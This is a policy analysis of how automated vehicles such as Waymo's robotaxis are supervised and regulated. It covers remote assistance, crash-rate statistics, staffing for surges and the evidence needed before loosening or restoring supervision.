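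In July 2026, the administration was working on rules for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). NHTSA has also planned to seek comments on objective, repeatable tests of driving systems. A track test could show whether a car stops for a school bus when its software recognises one, but the test would have to include the remote assistant to show whether the assistant gives the right answer when the software is unsure.

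The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill pending in Congress, would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case and limit the states' power to regulate automated vehicles. Another pending bill would let emergency officials nationwide order the vehicles away from a scene.

Federal law already overrides conflicting state standards for vehicle design. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation warned that this might invalidate a provision in an earlier version of SB 1246 that had the highway patrol approve vehicles' override systems. The final law dropped that provision. States' authority to regulate staff, emergency response and permits is more secure, but a broad federal law could narrow it too.

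The table compares the main rules as of December 2026. China is left out because its requirements differ between cities.

| Place | Who is responsible | Must a person watch continuously? | Response time | Remote staff's location and licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Technical supervisor and the vehicle's keeper | No | Without culpable delay | Driving licence and technical qualification |
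| Great Britain, once the Act is fully in force | Licensed operator | Depends on regulations | Depends on regulations | Depends on regulations |
| Japan | Operator and its appointed supervisor | A supervisor must be on duty throughout | Immediate action after a crash | On board or at a monitoring station |
| California now | Manufacturer | No, but the company must monitor each vehicle's status | 30 seconds to answer emergency officials | Any country, with a valid licence |
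| California from July 2028 | Manufacturer | No, as now | Also immediate dispatch of technicians | Remote drivers in the US, assistants as now |
| Texas | Authorised company | No | None set | None set |
| US federal rules | Manufacturer, for defects and crash reports | No | None set | None set |

### Should the law prescribe staffing or results?

A prescriptive rule requires a company to take specific actions, such as hiring licensed staff or answering within 30 seconds. An outcome standard sets a result, such as a limit on how long the company's vehicles may block traffic, and lets the company choose how to meet it.

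Unions generally favour prescriptive rules. The Service Employees International Union argues that companies should not leave emergency crews to deal with their vehicles. Groups representing California's highway patrol officers, police chiefs and firefighters also supported the bill. With a prescriptive rule, a city can check before an emergency whether a company has technicians on duty, whereas with an outcome standard it may learn of a shortage only after an ambulance is late.

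Companies reply that detailed rules become outdated and may require the wrong thing. SB 1246's start date partly meets the industry's request to try the April rules first, because by July 2028 the state will have two years of experience with the 30-second rule.

Reason Foundation objected that the original ten-minute deadline for technicians ignored geography and traffic. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation called a maximum arrival time unreasonable because a crash elsewhere can delay anyone. This is a good argument against a deadline that applies to every case, but it is weak against the 90% target in the earlier version, which allowed for some late arrivals. The DMV could still adopt such a target in its guidelines, with longer times for rural areas.

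Cities want protection for their emergency services and more say over where automated vehicles operate. The National Association of City Transportation Officials' *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026) responds to NHTSA's proposed national framework with recommendations for safe and accessible services. A California bill in 2024 would have required local approval for commercial robotaxi services, but it died in committee. Great Britain's pilot scheme gives local taxi authorities the power of approval. Local approval lets a city insist on better emergency response, but a company might then face different rules in each city, and a city could use its power to protect existing taxi services.

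Disabled people need driverless services that are both available and designed for them to use. The National Federation of the Blind has long opposed laws that would require a licensed driver in a fully automated vehicle, because such laws would prevent blind people from travelling alone. Wheelchair users also need vehicles they can board, and some passengers need a person to help them in and out. Remote staff can talk to a passenger but cannot fasten a wheelchair. Requiring help at the kerb for those who need it would serve disabled people better than requiring a licensed driver in every car.

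Outcome standards work best for events that happen often enough to measure. If automated vehicles in San Francisco drive roughly 100,000 miles a day and have about one reported incident per 17,000 miles, they would have more than 500 reported incidents in three months. That is enough to detect a change of about a fifth from one quarter to the next. The DMV could limit the minutes of blocked traffic per million miles and let each company decide whether to meet the limit with better software, more assistants or more technicians.

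This approach does not work for a citywide power cut or earthquake, because an unprepared company may go years without facing one. Rules on reserve staff, communications capacity and joint exercises are more useful for these events, since an inspector can check compliance in advance. The DMV could require each company to show once a year, in an exercise with local dispatchers, that it can clear several hundred stopped vehicles within a set time.

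Licence and location rules are harder to defend for remote assistants, whose error rates would be more informative than their licences or locations. A regulator could measure error rates by having assistants answer a sample of real requests with known answers, including requests about rare situations such as a stopped school bus. The test would be equally fair to an engineer in Germany, a licensed driver in Manila and a person in Nevada whose disability prevents them from driving.

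## Planning when and how to reduce supervision

Laws can set out who supervises driverless vehicles, but regulators also have to decide when a company has shown enough evidence to run more of them with less supervision. Approving this too early puts other road users at risk, while waiting too long leaves people doing driving that a machine might do more safely.

### From safety drivers to freeways

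Companies usually reduce supervision in five steps, each of which needs different evidence.

| Step | What changes | Evidence that could justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with a safety driver | The car meets real traffic | Results from simulation and a closed course |
| Driverless tests | Nobody on board can correct a mistake | Analysis of past takeovers, and proof that staff can recover a stopped car |
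| Paid service | Passengers depend on the car and the remote staff | Few crashes in driverless tests, and procedures for stranded or sick passengers |
| Wider area | Streets, weather and driving habits differ | Tests in the new area, and technicians close enough to reach it |
| Higher speeds | Crashes do more damage, and a stopped car is in more danger | Correct handling of lane closures, breakdowns and police at speed |

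Few companies get through all five. In California, 36 companies have a permit to test with a driver, six have received permits for driverless testing, and three have received permits for driverless deployment, according to the California State Assembly. Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix in 2020 but did not offer freeway trips to the public until November 2025, as Holt reports. A year later, it offered them in only five of its 13 operating areas, by Aguilar Prieto's count, and then paused all freeway trips.

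Removing the safety driver is the hardest step to justify, because all the road evidence up to that point comes from cars with a person ready to intervene. Engineers can simulate what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over. But they have to guess how other road users would have reacted, and the simulation leaves out any hazard that both the car and the safety driver missed.

### How many miles it takes to show a low death rate

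Deaths matter most, but they are so rare that a fleet has to drive an enormous distance to show anything about them. If deaths occur independently at a rate of r per mile, the probability of driving n miles without one is

e^(−r × n)

This falls to 5% when n is about 3/r, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is roughly −3. A fleet that drives 3/r miles without a death has therefore shown, at 95% confidence, that its death rate is below r.

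The US rate in the first half of 2026 was 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026), so a fleet would need about 294 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 rate of 1.09 to calculate a figure of 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. At its February 2026 pace of four million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would cover 294 million miles in about 17 months.

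Each death raises the requirement.

| Deaths observed | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.02 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 294 million |
| 1 | 465 million |
| 2 | 617 million |
| 3 | 760 million |

A fleet much safer than human drivers could still fail the zero-death test. If its true death rate were half the human rate, it would have a 22% chance of driving 294 million miles without a death. At a fifth of the human rate, the chance would be 55%. Measuring the rate precisely takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock found that estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 deaths would be expected.

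Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a row of vehicles waiting at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. If that was the only fatal crash, the true rate of fatal crashes could still be as high as about 1.75 per 100 million miles. Waymo does not report deaths separately. It says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison.

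The national rate is also an awkward benchmark for a city fleet. It includes rural roads and freeways, and it divides deaths by the miles of all vehicles. A fleet's record counts every fatal crash in which one of its cars is struck, but its mileage covers only its own cars. When two vehicles collide, the national total includes the miles of both, while the fleet's total may include the miles of only one.

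### Why injury crashes give an earlier answer

More common outcomes need fewer miles. The table applies the 3/r rule to the human crash rates that Waymo uses for city streets where it operates.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed if none occur |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Crash in which any airbag deploys | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
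| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |

Waymo's results in Atlanta illustrate the difference. Over 8.6 million miles there, its cars had no crashes with serious injuries, which its website lists as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would have had about two over that distance, so a fleet that was no safer would still have had a 15% chance of having none. The evidence for crashes with any injury is much stronger, because Waymo's cars had about seven compared with an expected 55.

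The rate of injury crashes can still be a poor guide to the rate of deaths. A fleet might avoid most minor collisions but have a rare fault that causes exceptionally severe ones, such as hitting a road crew at full speed. Regulators can use injury data to approve the next reduction in supervision, but they should look separately for such faults.

### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo's comparison covers all its driverless miles to June 2026 except those on freeways. We derived the crash counts below from the reductions Waymo publishes. We then calculated the intervals from those counts with a standard method for rare events, treating the human crash rates as exact.

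| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Any airbag deployed | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |

Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. They had seven with pedestrians instead of 93, and nine with cyclists instead of 65. The percentage reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of 169, and these now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

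Waymo's own researchers produced this comparison, but they published the method in peer-reviewed journals and anyone can download the data. Jang cites an earlier study of theirs, from 2024, which covered the first 7.1 million miles and found a similar result of 80% fewer injury crashes.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers, using data that end in 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) describes this comparison, which is the study by Teoh and colleagues. Waymo's cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Because the study included only 64 Waymo crashes, the 95% confidence interval for this reduction runs from about 60% to 76%. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost exactly the reduction Waymo found.

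The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a third comparison, based on liability claims over 25.3 million miles. As *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises it, property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers, and injury claims were 92% lower.

These results cannot be extended to other companies. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company discloses its driverless mileage. Even the independent study depends on mileage data that Waymo supplied voluntarily.

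### Objections to the benchmark

The average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and people driving old cars without modern safety equipment. Swiss Re partly addressed the difference in cars by comparing Waymo with drivers of recent models, and Waymo still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims. It is harder to compare Waymo with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

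Another objection is that an empty robotaxi has nobody inside to injure. This must explain some of the reduction in injuries, but probably not much of it. Airbags deploy whether or not a Waymo has passengers, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by the same 82%.

The crash figures for human drivers also need adjusting. Waymo raises the human injury rate because it assumes that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, an estimate that may not fit every city. It also gives more weight to the human crash rates of the districts where its cars drive most, but lacks the data to adjust for time of day.

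These choices may help explain why the results for individual cities differ so much. In San Francisco, Waymo found 90% fewer injury crashes, whereas IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. In Austin, IIHS found 4% more crashes than human drivers had, though this was based on very little driving, while Waymo's more recent figures show 84% fewer injury crashes. The studies measured different outcomes in different years, so they do not contradict each other, but a city should not rely on any single percentage when planning for its own streets.

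Waymo's 183 injury crashes are enough to measure an 82% reduction, because the precision of the comparison depends mainly on the number of crashes in the smaller fleet. Some safety campaigners object that Waymo has driven only a tiny fraction of the trillions of miles Americans drive each year, but this is a weak objection for injuries.

A more important gap is that Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car. If a Waymo stops suddenly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the comparison leaves that crash out. It also leaves out cases where a Waymo blocks an ambulance or passes a stopped school bus. Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, argues that regulators should test vehicles in such exceptional situations as well as in normal driving.

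Waymo's safety record also reflects the work of the remote staff, technicians and emergency crews who supported its cars. The company says remote assistance has helped it expand safely. The same cars with half as many staff per vehicle would be a different system, and a low crash rate in the past would be weaker evidence that it is safe.

### When old miles count for less

A fleet's past mileage is direct evidence only about the software it ran and the places where it drove. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions, explaining that dividing them would make the comparison less precise. The fleet still drives too little to check deaths separately for recent software, but it now drives enough to check injuries. It covered about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or 17 million a month. At its average rate, it would have about 11 injury crashes a month. An update that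 doubled the rate would raise that to about 22, which should be enough to prompt an investigation.

For each major software update, engineers need to count not only crashes but also mistakes that usually do no harm, such as illegal passes and entries into closed lanes. In 2025, a software change made Waymo's cars illegally pass school buses. Crash data would not have revealed the problem, because the recall listed no collisions.

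Moving to a new city weakens the evidence in a similar way. A regulator could account for this by counting each mile driven elsewhere as a fraction of a mile in the new city. At one tenth, Waymo's 271 million miles would count as 27 million. That would be enough to draw some conclusions about serious injuries, which requires 14 million miles, but far too little to draw any about deaths. The regulator would have to judge the fraction, which should be lower for a snowy city than for one like Phoenix.

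In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety specialists, one researcher criticises RAND's calculation for assuming no earlier evidence of safety. Companies already have evidence from design reviews and tests before they put a car on the road, so a better question is how much the driving adds to it. The researcher also warns that confidence after a period of safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand, so a company that starts in a new city with weak evidence cannot quickly make up for that by driving.

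### Staffing a city of 500,000 vehicles

A city also has to plan for the remote assistants a larger automated fleet needs. Suppose it has 500,000 vehicles and expects the automated share to rise from 0.1% to 1% and then to 10%. Each automated vehicle averages 7.9 miles an hour over the whole day and needs remote help once every 20 miles, and each request takes one minute of an assistant's time. The last column assumes that better software has cut requests to one every 200 miles.

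| | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 10%, fewer requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated vehicles | 500 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Requests an hour | 198 | 1,975 | 19,750 | 1,975 |
| Assistants busy on average | 3 | 33 | 330 | 33 |
| Assistants on duty if at most 1% of requests may wait | 9 | 48 | 374 | 48 |
| Time to clear a surge | 18 minutes | 66 minutes | 3.7 hours | 11 hours |
| Technicians busy on a bad evening | 2 | 22 | 220 | 220 |

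In the surge, a tenth of the fleet sends a help request at once, each of these requests takes two minutes to handle, and routine requests continue. San Francisco's power cut was arguably worse, with nearly two stoppages for each Waymo in the affected area. On the bad evening, 2% of the fleet needs a technician within three hours, and each visit takes 40 minutes, including travel.

Because the software improves, everyday requests still occupy only 33 assistants after the fleet grows tenfold. If the company staffs only for those requests, it will have 48 people on duty for 50,000 vehicles, and about 15 of them will be free when the surge begins. Its cars are better and its staff costs are much lower, but the city could be blocked all night. A regulator who looks only at the falling request rate would miss this risk and approve the expansion.

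In the last case, the company would need about 1,030 assistants to clear the surge in ten minutes. A trained reserve could supply some of the 130 or so assistants that the city needs during a surge at the 1% stage. At 10%, the company would have to prevent most of the simultaneous requests, for instance by installing new software on a small part of the fleet first.

Technicians are harder to replace with software, because somebody has to go to a car that will not move. Companies could share crews or hire local towing firms, but in a citywide emergency every company would need them at once. The city should therefore plan where technicians will wait and which streets they need to clear first.

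These numbers are for a fleet run by one company. If several companies ran it instead, each would need its own reserve, so together they would employ more people. But a fault in one company's software would stop only part of the fleet.

### When to loosen supervision and when to restore it

A city or state can turn these calculations into conditions that a company must meet before it adds vehicles. The thresholds below are examples.

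| Measure | Allow the next step if | Restore supervision if |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes | The whole confidence interval is below the local human rate | The rate doubles after an update |
| Remote help | At most 1% of requests wait over 30 seconds, and the company passes a surge test | Long waits recur in two months of a quarter |
| Stopped vehicles | Staff clear 95% from traffic lanes within 15 minutes | A vehicle blocks an emergency crew for more than ten minutes |
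| Rare scenes | No entries in 3,000 encounters with closed lanes | The same mistake recurs after the company reports a fix |

The first three measures are best used to limit fleet size. A regulator could let a company expand its fleet by half each time it met them for a full quarter, and freeze the fleet when it did not. This would require companies to report their request rates, waiting times and minutes of blocked traffic.

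A surge test should use the staff on duty. The company could send its control room several hundred simulated requests without warning while local dispatchers call its emergency line. Technicians could also recover a few dozen cars parked around the city for the exercise. The company can't tell from written procedures whether people will answer the phone, as San Francisco's dispatchers learned during the power cut.

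The figure of 3,000 closures comes from the same 3/r rule. If a car passes 3,000 closures without entering one, we can say with 95% confidence that it enters fewer than one in 1,000. A hundred test cars with safety drivers on board, each passing five closures a night, would reach 3,000 in six nights. The evidence would be weaker if they kept passing the same few closures, so the test should cover different layouts, lighting and weather.

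Such a test would suit Waymo's return to California's freeways, since the California DMV does not appear to have published a numerical threshold for proving that the cars are ready. According to Holt, Waymo restarted public freeway trips in Phoenix first after the May pause and planned to extend them later to Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area. Returning one city at a time was sensible, but it did not prevent the November incidents.

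A company can restore supervision without stopping its whole service. It can put safety drivers back in cars on freeways while continuing to run cars without them on ordinary streets, or monitor cars more closely in one district. It can bring safety drivers back quickly only if it still has trained ones. A safety driver could not control Tesla's Cybercab, so a company running a fleet of Cybercabs can only slow the cars down, run fewer of them or stop the service. This is a good reason to demand stronger evidence before such vehicles replace ones that a person can drive.

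### How official plans compare

California has the most detailed sequence of steps, but most official plans give more detail on how a service may start than on how large it may grow.

| Place | Steps | Main condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| California | Safety driver, driverless tests, deployment, with separate approval for paid rides | Test miles and a safety case |
| Great Britain | Small pilots, then full licensing, planned for late 2027 | Permits and local consent for taxi-like services, then rules still to come |
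| China | City pilots in designated areas | City approval and one remote officer per three vehicles |
| Texas | A single authorisation | The company's statement that its vehicles meet the state's requirements |

California requires 50,000 test miles in each of the two test phases for cars, and 500,000 for heavy trucks, according to the California DMV. At least 200,000 of the truck miles must be driven in California, according to the law firm Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026).

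Driving these distances can reveal basic faults but provides almost no evidence about crash rates. At the human crash rate on the streets where Waymo operates, 50,000 miles of driving would produce about 0.2 injury crashes. A car five times as dangerous as a human driver would still have a 39% chance of covering that distance without one. The safety case therefore has to provide nearly all the evidence for removing the safety driver.

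The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) describes the further approval that paid rides need. Waymo's first application took eight months, and its expansions in 2024 and 2025 took 42 and 54 days. The latest expansion, which added large parts of the state and a new vehicle, took 198 days. In May 2026, the commission's staff asked Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions. Waymo described its response teams and procedures, and the staff approved the plan in August.

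San Diego's public transport agency had protested that stopped Waymos could block its buses and trolleys, and gave San Francisco's power cut as an example. The commission's staff ruled the protest out of scope because they were judging only whether the passenger safety plan met existing requirements. They noted that the DMV is responsible for safe driving on public roads. Murga (2026) reports in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* that San Diego officials called again for more local control in November, after the freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station.

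The commission had rejected local vetoes to avoid a patchwork of rules. It could keep that policy and still require a joint exercise with the local transport agency and emergency services before each expansion. The agency could use the exercise to show that its concern was justified, or learn that it was not.

### The case for speed and the case for caution

If Waymo's cars are as safe as its figures suggest, delay means more deaths and injuries. Waymo estimates that its cars prevent one serious-injury crash about every eight days at four million miles a week. At the same rates, delaying its growth from 4,000 to 20,000 vehicles by a year would lead to about 220 more such crashes. This assumes that every robotaxi mile replaces a mile driven by a person. If only half do, because the rest are driven empty, the number falls to about 105.

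Experience on the road may also make the cars safer. In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) show how small short-term risks may lead to larger gains later, and ask how policy could encourage rapid learning. The benefit depends on companies fixing the problems they find. Waymo had repeated problems with school buses and construction zones after it had reported fixes, which is a reason not to assume they will.

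Supporters of faster expansion also object to a double standard. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety officials, says people have expected these vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. U.S. traffic deaths totaled 36,640 in 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). Smart Cities Dive reports that Adkins wants regulators to rely on data from millions of miles of driving and not overreact to a viral video.

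He is right about crash rates, but a single incident can still reveal a fault that every car in the fleet shares. The risk also falls on people who, unlike robotaxi passengers, did not choose it, such as road workers and patients in blocked ambulances.

A company that moves too fast can also lose the public's trust, and with it the safety benefits of automation. Uber stopped testing for nine months after the crash in Tempe. Cruise lost its driverless permits in California after its car dragged a woman in 2023, and its parent, General Motors, gave up the robotaxi business the following year.

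By the same arithmetic, delaying Waymo's whole expansion by a week for a surge test would mean two to four more serious-injury crashes, while suspending a fleet of 20,000 cars for six months would mean about 65 to 140 more. The test would therefore be worth the delay if it lowered the chance of such a suspension by about three percentage points, even without counting any ambulance delays it might prevent. A year's pause for the whole fleet would be much harder to justify on these numbers, unless regulators had found a fault that does not appear in the crash record.
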